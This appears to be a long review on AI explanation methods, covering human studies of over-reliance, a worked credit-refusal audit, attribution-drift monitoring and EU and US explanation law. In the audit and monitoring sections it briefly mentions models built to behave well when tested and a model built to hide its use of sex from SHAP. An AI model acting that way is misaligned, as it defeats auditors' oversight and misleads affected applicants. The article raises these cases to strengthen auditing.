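where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts do not explain. If the logit of "goal" is 6, with 4 from "football", 1 from "news" and 1 left over, removing the football contribution lowers it to 2. The researchers developed a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text.

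Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B, which uses this design, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments, the performance loss from adding concepts did not grow with scale, and the models' measured interpretability improved.

However, the exact sum covers only the last step and does not show how the rest of the network classified a text as being about football. A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still be correct, but a reader would not learn that gender had affected the output.

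Familiar masks also do not help when a fact appears twice in a prompt. Models trained this way all share the same list of concepts, but two training runs can still produce models that use those concepts differently.

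## How people use explanations, and when they are misled

A faithful attribution can still lead to a bad decision if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens. The results seem to conflict, largely because researchers have measured three different effects: whether an explanation makes people more confident, whether it improves their decisions, and whether it helps them notice that the model is wrong.

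### Measuring the three effects

Confidence is the easiest to measure. Participants rate how sure they are of an answer, usually from 1 to 5, with and without the explanation.

To measure how explanations affect decisions, researchers compare the correct answers of people who see explanations with those of a control group. If the control group works without any AI, the measured effect of the explanation also includes the effect of the AI's prediction. A fair test of the explanation shows the control group the same prediction without the explanation.

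Measuring error detection requires cases in which the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covered only cases with correct advice, so a participant who followed it blindly would have done best. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

where a is how often people answer correctly when the AI is right, and r, the recovery rate, is how often they do so when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people have a = 70% and r = 50%. They get 56 + 10 = 66 cases right. A persuasive explanation that changes a to 95% and r to 20% raises the total to 76 + 4 = 80. Decisions have improved on average, but people now miss 16 of the AI's 20 errors, up from 10.

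People can have a high recovery rate because they ignore the AI, which keeps them from adopting its mistakes but also from benefiting when it is right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%) when the AI contradicted it, but switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) when they were wrong and the AI was right.

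### More confidence without better answers

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by showing them one after the other. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which the solver picks the picture that completes a pattern. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a paragraph from a language model in one block of puzzles and a heatmap in the other, made by covering parts of the image and recording how much the model's score changed.

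| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it may have come from looking at the same puzzle for a third time, because the study had no comparison group that did so without an explanation.

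Professionals over-trust explanations too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used a tool for generalized additive models, which are simple enough to plot each feature's effect directly. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions about the affected features:

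- For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed.
- They included education twice, in two forms, which splits its importance between two columns. Three noticed.
- They gave federal employees three different job labels. One noticed.

Ten of the 11 participants recognized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, but the researchers had asked them exactly that. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious. This happened even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations, though less often among experienced participants. The first study shows that the tools often failed to reveal faults, but it cannot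 show that they made people worse at finding them, because nobody in it worked without a tool.

Satisfaction ratings would not reveal that an explanation had misled people, because someone who believes a false explanation has no reason to be dissatisfied with it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues cite work by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said an explanation was and how much it influenced them. Ratings sometimes agree with performance, but checking whether they do requires measuring performance. They disagreed in a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues on logic questions. People who saw the AI's probabilities rated their trust at 4.00 out of 5 and got 47.0% of the answers right, while people who saw explanations by human experts rated their trust at 3.80 and got 55.5% right.

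### Noticing that the model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. These weights are the model itself, not a post-hoc attribution that could be unfaithful to it, so any failure must come from how people used the information.

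People who saw a model with just two weights were best at guessing what it would predict. For ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown an eight-feature model with its weights hidden.

The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US median, gave the same result.

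In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. This experiment also measured the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a model predict $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which means they gave the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the advice about the same weight whether they saw a simple model's parameters or only a larger model's predictions.

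Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved people's corrections and removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights, which fits this explanation. But even with the warning, seeing the weights did not help.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations drawn on images help clinicians who work with a systematically biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians in 13 US states saw explanations and 231 did not. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two descriptions came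 without AI, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy.

With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over that baseline. With the biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the prediction, so it does not show how much the explanations added. The result for the biased model is more informative, because exposing bias is one of the main reasons for showing explanations. It also agrees with the earlier dog-breed study, in which heatmaps did not lead people to reject a model that relied on a shortcut.

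### Fluent prose and people without expertise

In a widely quoted experiment, the second by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students attempted ten visual puzzles. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the model's probabilities.

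These explanations were prose rather than attributions, so the 16.2% is not evidence about SHAP. The difference is also uncertain. Each group had 20 people and four wrong answers per person, so the percentages correspond to about 13 and 30 of 80 opportunities. Differences in recovery across the four support conditions were not statistically significant (p = .055). SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the first version of the paper claimed a "Persuasion Paradox" and that an August 2026 revision dropped the phrase.

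Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. The prose and the probabilities came from different models. The probability display also gave a figure for every possible answer, so it may have helped students by pointing to a good second choice. This matters because a student who realized that the AI was wrong but then chose another wrong answer did not count as having recovered.

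Which group does better overall depends on the AI's accuracy. Students followed correct advice 84.2% of the time with prose and 75.8% with probabilities. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the formula above gives 57.0% for prose and 60.5% for probabilities. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the students' rates stayed the same, the formula would give 70.6% for prose and 68.1% for probabilities.

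A larger experiment found the same trade-off. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI classified ten of the photographs correctly. The table shows how its help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
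|---|---|---|
| Only the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Grad-CAM, the only attribution method in the table, made little difference in either direction. Prose explanations increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. The added harm, compared with showing the prediction alone, was statistically significant. On average people still did best with prose, because the AI was usually right. But a missed melanoma is far worse than a false alarm, so the average is a poor guide to which display is safest.

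Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly affected them. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, however, the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and a prose explanation was not significant (p = .268).

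Xu and colleagues attribute the physicians' resilience to their expertise. That is plausible, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers that bad advice could change. The researchers therefore gave the same task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of students than of physicians were never right when the AI was wrong. Students may defer to the AI more, or they may know less and would have been wrong anyway.

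The physicians' one clear benefit from prose was a better match between their confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with prose and 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, prose weakened this match when the AI was wrong. A rise in confidence is therefore harmful only if it occurs whether or not the answer is right.

Fluent written explanations can mislead even people with medical training. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with saliency maps, written explanations, both or neither, and the written explanations led to over-reliance.

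### Where explanations helped

Prose had the opposite effect on error detection in the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI again answered six of them correctly.

| Support | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
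| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants given the language model's explanations had significantly higher overall accuracy than those given any other kind of support, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. The evidence on recovery is slightly weaker because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

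Annotations on images can help too. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. The trial's design and sample match those in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), which is almost certainly an earlier account of the same study.

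Gaube and colleagues had each participant look for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head CT scans. Participants saw every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases. The researchers found that annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding.

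Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with correct, annotated AI advice compared with no AI. If clinicians were right 80% of the time on their own, this would raise their accuracy to 88%. The figure includes the benefit of the AI's prediction, so it does not isolate the effect of the annotations. It also covers only correct advice, so it does not show whether annotations help clinicians notice the AI's errors.

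Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting the AI's correct advice did more harm than accepting its wrong advice. This result depends partly on the AI's accuracy. Its advice was correct in four of every five cases, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. An explanation that increases agreement is useful under these conditions, but could be harmful with a less accurate model.

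Yesil does not state how the software produced the annotations. If they came from a detector trained to locate bleeding, they are part of its prediction, not an attribution. The trial is therefore good evidence that showing clinicians where to look can help, but weaker evidence that saliency maps can.

### When the reader can check the explanation

One proposal, which would account for much of this pattern, is that explanations help when the reader can check them against the case. SmarterArticles sets out this argument and connects it to five experiments from 2023. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI, and argued that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. On this account, an explanation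 has to make the answer easier to check.

| Task | Explanation | What checking requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Prose | Rereading the passage | More correct answers |
| Bleeding in brain scans | Annotations | Looking for blood at the mark | Less rejection of correct advice |
| Visual puzzles | Prose | Translating words back into shapes | No gain over the prediction alone |
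| Moles, judged by lay people | Prose | Judging borders and colours without training | More agreement, whether the AI was right or wrong |
| Causes of respiratory failure | Explanations on images | Deciding which disease the marked area shows | No protection from a biased model |
| Apartment prices | The model's weights | Comparing the weights with an unusual apartment | Fewer corrections in three of four experiments |

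The two hospital studies show why the usefulness of an explanation depends on the task. A radiologist checking a head CT for blood can often tell whether it is there by looking at the marked spot. In a patient with respiratory failure, a marked area of the lung may fit more than one disease, so the marking does less to identify the cause. Annotations also cannot help in the same way when the AI misses a bleed, because the bleed is then left unmarked.

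The apartment experiments are the main difficulty for this condition. The mistake was easy to check, because the weights showed that each bathroom added $350,000, so three bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. People who saw the weights still corrected the price less than people who did not. An explanation that people can check may therefore not help if they do not think to check it, or if it distracts them from the case.

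The evidence for the condition also comes mostly from comparing separate studies. Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose suits a verbal task better than a visual one, but note that their experiments also differed in the model, the explanations and the probabilities. A more direct test would keep the task and prediction the same and change only how easily people can check the explanation.

Checking an explanation against the case can show whether the answer is right, but not whether the explanation is faithful. For example, a language model's argument about an LSAT passage can be valid even if the model chose its answer for other reasons.

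Users cannot check most feature attributions without access to the model. A loan officer who reads the attribution "income 3, debt 0" can look up the income and debt in the applicant's file, but nothing there shows how the model weighs them.

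## Precautions and monitoring for explanations in use

An applicant cannot query the lender's model, so the lender has to check an explanation before sending it. Each test described so far detects only some failures, but a lender can combine them into a five-step procedure.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | An explanation of the wrong output | Errors in the scores |
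| Choose a method and baseline | A comparison that doesn't fit the question | Readers who don't know the comparison |
| Run known-answer and stability checks | Software faults, wrong settings, sampling noise | Stable errors that occur only on this model |
| Query the model | Reasons that had no effect on the decision | Combinations nobody tries, and models built to behave well when tested |
| Record what failed | Recurring faults, and explanations swapped after the fact | Attempts that nobody recorded |

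### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a lender's model gives no credit for income that the lender has not verified:

f = 3·income·v − 2·debt

Here v is 1 if the income is verified and 0 otherwise, and the pass mark is 5. We give the formula so that readers know the right answers, but the lender's staff can only run the model. An applicant has an unverified income of 2 and a debt of 3. The score is −6, so the lender refuses the application.

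US lenders must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires them to disclose any factor, such as a bankruptcy, that triggers automatic refusal. If a scoring model and a human reviewer both assess the application, the reasons must come from the assessment the applicant failed. An attribution of the model's score would be irrelevant if a separate rule had already decided the case. Here the model alone decided, so the lender must identify which factors put this applicant below the pass mark.

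**The method and baseline.** The comment accepts two comparisons, which work as baselines. The lender may compare each factor's score with its average among applicants who only just passed, or with its average among all applicants. Let one typical applicant stand for each group. The one who just passed has a verified income of 4 and a debt of 3.5, which gives a score of 5. The typical applicant overall has a verified income of 3 and a debt of 1, which gives 7. These are the refused applicant's Shapley values:

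| Factor | Compared with someone who just passed | Compared with a typical applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −9 | −7.5 |
| Income | −3 | −1.5 |
| Debt | +1 | −4 |

Verification is the top reason in both columns, but the second reason is income in the first column and debt in the second. In the first column, debt counts in the applicant's favour. A lender that saw both columns before choosing its comparison could pick the more convenient reason, so it should choose the comparison before seeing either.

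Before explaining its own model, the lender can test the attribution software on a model whose correct scores are known. For the loan model f = 3·income − 2·debt, with the applicant at (2, 1) and the baseline at (1, 1), the software should return 3 for income and 0 for debt. If the lender adds a column that copies debt but that the model does not use, that column should also score 0. A different score suggests that the software computes conditional Shapley values, which can give nonzero scores to unused features. The lender can then run a randomization test on its own model to check that the scores depend on what that model learned.

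Running the software again with new random seeds reveals sampling noise. Suppose it estimates the first column from random orders. Income and verification each score −6 when income comes first, but score 0 and −12 respectively when verification comes first. With a single order, the software would return one pair or the other by chance. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.3, small enough to keep the ranking. Changing the applicant's income to 2.1 also barely changes the scores, which become −2.85 for income and −9.15 for verification.

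**Queries.** The lender now changes the stated reasons and runs the model:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income verified | 0 | Refused |
| Income raised to 4 | −6 | Refused |
| Debt lowered to 1 | −2 | Refused |
| Income verified and raised to 4 | 6 | Approved |
| Income verified, debt lowered to 1 | 4 | Refused |

Raising income alone has no effect, although income was the second reason in one of the two comparisons. An applicant who saw "income" on the notice and took a better-paid job would be refused again unless the lender verified the new income. The Shapley value of −3 is correct because it averages an effect of −6 when the income is verified and 0 when it is not. Only the fourth query, which changes two entries together, shows that the effect of income depends on verification. A model with 14 inputs has 91 such pairs, and some effects may appear only when three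 inputs change at once.

The queries also depend on how the model treats invented applicants. If the lender has real applicants with similar incomes and debts, comparing the decisions they received is a useful second check. These checks do not show that the applicant's debt was recorded correctly or that the refusal was justified.

The lender should keep a record of the comparison, the settings, all the queries and any reason that failed a check. Here, it might show that the verification reason passed every check, while income had no effect on its own. The lender also needs a rule, written beforehand, for what happens after a failure, such as sending the case to a person. Otherwise staff may rerun the software until every check passes, and an auditor who sees only the final explanation won't know about the earlier failures.

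### A checklist for reporting an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, written for research papers and applied studies, that would make such a record complete enough for someone else to reproduce and interpret the scores. The last column shows how the lender might fill it in for the comparison with someone who just passed.

| Item | What to report | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
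| R1 | The model, its training data and the output explained | Credit score, one refusal |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | Three factors, signed scores |
| R3 | The baseline | Verified income 4, debt 3.5 |
| R4 | What replaces an absent feature | The baseline's value |
| R5 | The path or sampling scheme | All six orders of the factors |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't | Scores add up to −11; unused features score 0 |
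| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation |
| R8 | The result of a randomization test | Similarity to scores from a randomized model |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity 6; scores move by 0.15 when income rises by 0.1 |
| R10 | Failure modes that may apply | Income and verification interact |

The infidelity of 6 comes from resetting one factor at a time to the baseline. The score for debt matches the resulting change in the output exactly, but the scores for income and verification are each off by 3, so the average squared gap is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6. This is another sign that income and verification act together.

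Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with their own credit-risk model, a tree ensemble with 14 columns. They report 1,000 reference applicants and an infidelity of 0.012, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The example is short enough to copy, but it omits the measure of stability that item R9 of their checklist requires. It also reports a comparison with "random weights" without explaining what was randomized in a tree model.

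The more important limitation is that the checklist sets no passing scores, so a lender could complete every item while reporting a very poor infidelity score. It also has no item on whether the intended reader understood the result. The checklist makes a misleading attribution easier for an expert to recognize, and Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

### Monitoring attributions after deployment

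A check at launch says nothing about next year's applicants, so some companies track attributions over time. Mougan and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Compute Shapley values for held-out cases from the original data.
2. Compute them for new cases, using the same model.
3. Train a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
4. If it does better than chance on cases it has not seen, report a shift.

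If the attributions have the same distribution in both periods, the second classifier's AUROC should be about 0.5, the value for guessing. If it is higher, the classifier's most important features indicate where to look for the change.

Monitoring attributions can reveal changes that monitoring predictions misses. In the loan model f = 3·income − 2·debt, suppose average income rises by 2 and average debt by 3. The average score stays the same, because 3·2 − 2·3 = 0. With a fixed baseline, the average attribution rises by 6 for income and falls by 6 for debt. Monitoring the inputs would also detect this change, but it would equally flag a shift in a column that the model never uses.

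This works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the software instead uses the current month's average applicant as the baseline, the average attribution of every feature in a linear model is always zero, even if incomes and debts change. The spread of the scores could still change.

Commercial tools use simpler comparisons. Google's documentation for Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, defines skew as a difference from the training data and drift as a change between periods in production. A monitor that compares each month only with the previous one can miss a slow change that a comparison with the training data would reveal.

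Amazon's documentation for SageMaker Clarify describes a score based on the ranking of features. It lists the features in their current order of importance, but gives each one the attribution a it had in training:

DCG = Σᵢ aᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where i is the feature's current rank. Dividing by the value for the original order gives a score of 1 if the order has not changed. The default alarm sounds below 0.90.

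Suppose the training attributions were 5 for verification, 3 for income and 2 for debt, and that income has since overtaken verification. The sum is now 3 + 5/1.585 + 2/2 = 7.15, compared with 7.89 originally. The score is the ratio of the two, 0.906, which doesn't trigger an alarm even though the most important feature has changed. If every attribution had doubled instead, the score would have stayed at 1 because the order would be the same. A lender that cares about the first reason on its notices should monitor that reason directly.

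These monitors detect changes in the applicants or in the model's behaviour, not whether the attributions were faithful to begin with. A model built to hide its use of sex from SHAP could produce the same low attributions for sex every month, and a program that always printed the same list of attributions would never show drift. A monitor can also miss a harmful change in the outside world. If people with a given income and debt become less likely to repay, but the applicants' data look the same as before, a fixed model gives them the same scores and attributions.

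The lender therefore also needs to monitor repayments and repeat the query check on a random sample of refusals. If all 59 refusals in a sample pass, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of refusals would fail that check. The lender needs a larger sample to rule out rarer failures.

### Using a model that needs no post-hoc explanation

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that effort spent on explaining black box models is often misdirected. A separate explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because one that did could replace the model. An explanation model that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a person usually cannot tell which group their case belongs to. Rudin would instead use models simple enough to read, such as short rule lists or scorecards.

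Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful features, careful data preparation often removes most of the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. In one of her examples, a rule list using only age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool from earlier sections. This is good evidence that a secret model may be unnecessary, but rearrest is hard to predict with any model, so a more complex one had little chance to do better. Her argument is also weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

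A lender can measure the difference in accuracy by training a simple model and a complex one and testing both on the same held-out applicants. If the complex model makes 20 fewer mistakes per 10,000 applications, the lender has to decide whether that improvement is worth a less certain explanation for everyone else. A good simple model may take more expert work to build, but the lender should also count the work of checking the complex model's explanations.

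People may also fail to understand an interpretable model or to notice its mistakes, as the earlier experiments with apartment prices and generalized additive models showed. Those results weaken the claim that a readable model will produce better decisions, but the model's weights are still faithful, so an expert who checks them is at least checking the model itself.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model judges every group by the same criteria. In their example, two applicants who differ only in their group both get a loan, but the explanations give one more credit for income and penalize the other more for debt. Equal outcomes would hide this difference. However, the difference does not prove that the model treated the applicants differently, because the explanation method may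 have introduced it. Reading an interpretable model would show whether group membership was an input, although another input might still act as a proxy for it.

Even with an interpretable model such as a scorecard, the lender must decide which applicants to compare someone with. The formula in the worked case has only three inputs and anyone can read it, yet the second reason for the refusal still depends on that choice.

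### Risk catalogues and standards

Some documents on AI risk treat misleading explanations as a separate hazard. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) lists explanations that do not reflect a model's biases, attacks that manipulate explanation methods, and written reasoning that is inconsistent with a language model's output. A developer can use this list to decide what to test, but it does not set a limit on how unfaithful an explanation may be.

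In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines explanation accuracy as the requirement that an explanation correctly reflect why a system produced an output or how the system works. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the system's decision. The other three principles are that a system should provide explanations, that its users should be able to understand them, and that it should operate only within the limits of its knowledge.

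An unfaithful attribution fails the NIST principle that explanations should be accurate, even if it is convincing. A correct score that misleads its reader may instead fail the principle that users should understand explanations. However, the principles are voluntary and include no test for settling a dispute about a particular refusal.

### The right to an explanation under EU data protection law

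*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment. The company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

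The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how the result came about. The national court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

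An unfaithful attribution should fail this test because it does not describe the procedure that was applied. Some correct attributions could also fail. In the first comparison above, debt scored +1, so a lender that listed only negative factors would omit it even though the model used it. The query table is closer to what the court suggested, because it shows the applicant that verification and an income of 4 would together have changed the decision.

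It is harder to prove that an explanation is false. The Austrian court had warned that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could provide incorrect information unchecked. An expert it appointed wanted the customer to receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. The EU court did not make these disclosures a general minimum. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not let trade secrets normally override the customer's request.

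The right applies only to automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox's commentary *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore cannot always avoid the duty by having someone else make the final decision.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

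The AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in credit assessment. Article 13 covers what a system's supplier must tell the organization using it. The system must be transparent enough for that organization to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe features that help explain the output.

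An attribution tool that identified the wrong factors would hardly help a lender interpret the output, but Article 13 does not require any particular faithfulness test. A supplier could truthfully state that its system displays SHAP scores without showing how well those scores match the model. A lender buying such a system should also ask for the results of known-answer tests.

Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person who believes a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation from the organization that made it. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so the data protection ruling may matter more for a fully automated refusal.

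An unfaithful attribution should not satisfy Article 86 either, because a false reason is not a main element of the decision. But the article's wording is less explicit than the court's and does not specify how to check an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organization, asks in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidelines that would make explanations useful to consumers and connect them to enforcement.

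*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

It is therefore unclear whether applicants can already use Article 86. The article covers "high-risk" systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to credit assessment until December 2027. One could argue that the article applies now because it refers directly to the Act's list of uses. The more cautious reading is that it has little effect until the classification rules apply. Even then, the Act will generally cover an older system only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities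 have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

### US rules on credit refusals

The US rules are the most explicit about faithfulness. Under the CFPB comment, the reasons on a refusal notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that the lender also cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. A notice based on an attribution that named a factor the model never used would break these rules.

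A correct but unhelpful reason can satisfy the rules, which protect applicants from false reasons better than from reasons they will misread as advice. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" instead of saying that the applicant had lived at their address too briefly. In the worked case, a notice that listed "income" second might be acceptable, although a higher income alone would not have changed the decision.

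The two accepted comparisons also suit a traditional scorecard better than a complex model. A scorecard gives each factor its own points, which the lender can compare with the average. In the invented model, income has no points of its own because its effect depends on verification. Shapley values give each factor a number, but the rules do not establish that this number is the right substitute for points. The rules allow other methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons, but this phrase is hard to interpret when the factors have no separate scores.

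The CFPB issued two circulars on this subject, one about complex algorithms and the other about the proper use of its sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because the regulation and the official comment are still in place.

A separate rule, effective from 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it affected different groups unequally. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists this and two other changes, none of which concerns the reasons on refusal notices. A lender still has to name the factors its model used, but an applicant can no longer challenge those factors under Regulation B merely because they exclude one group more often than another.
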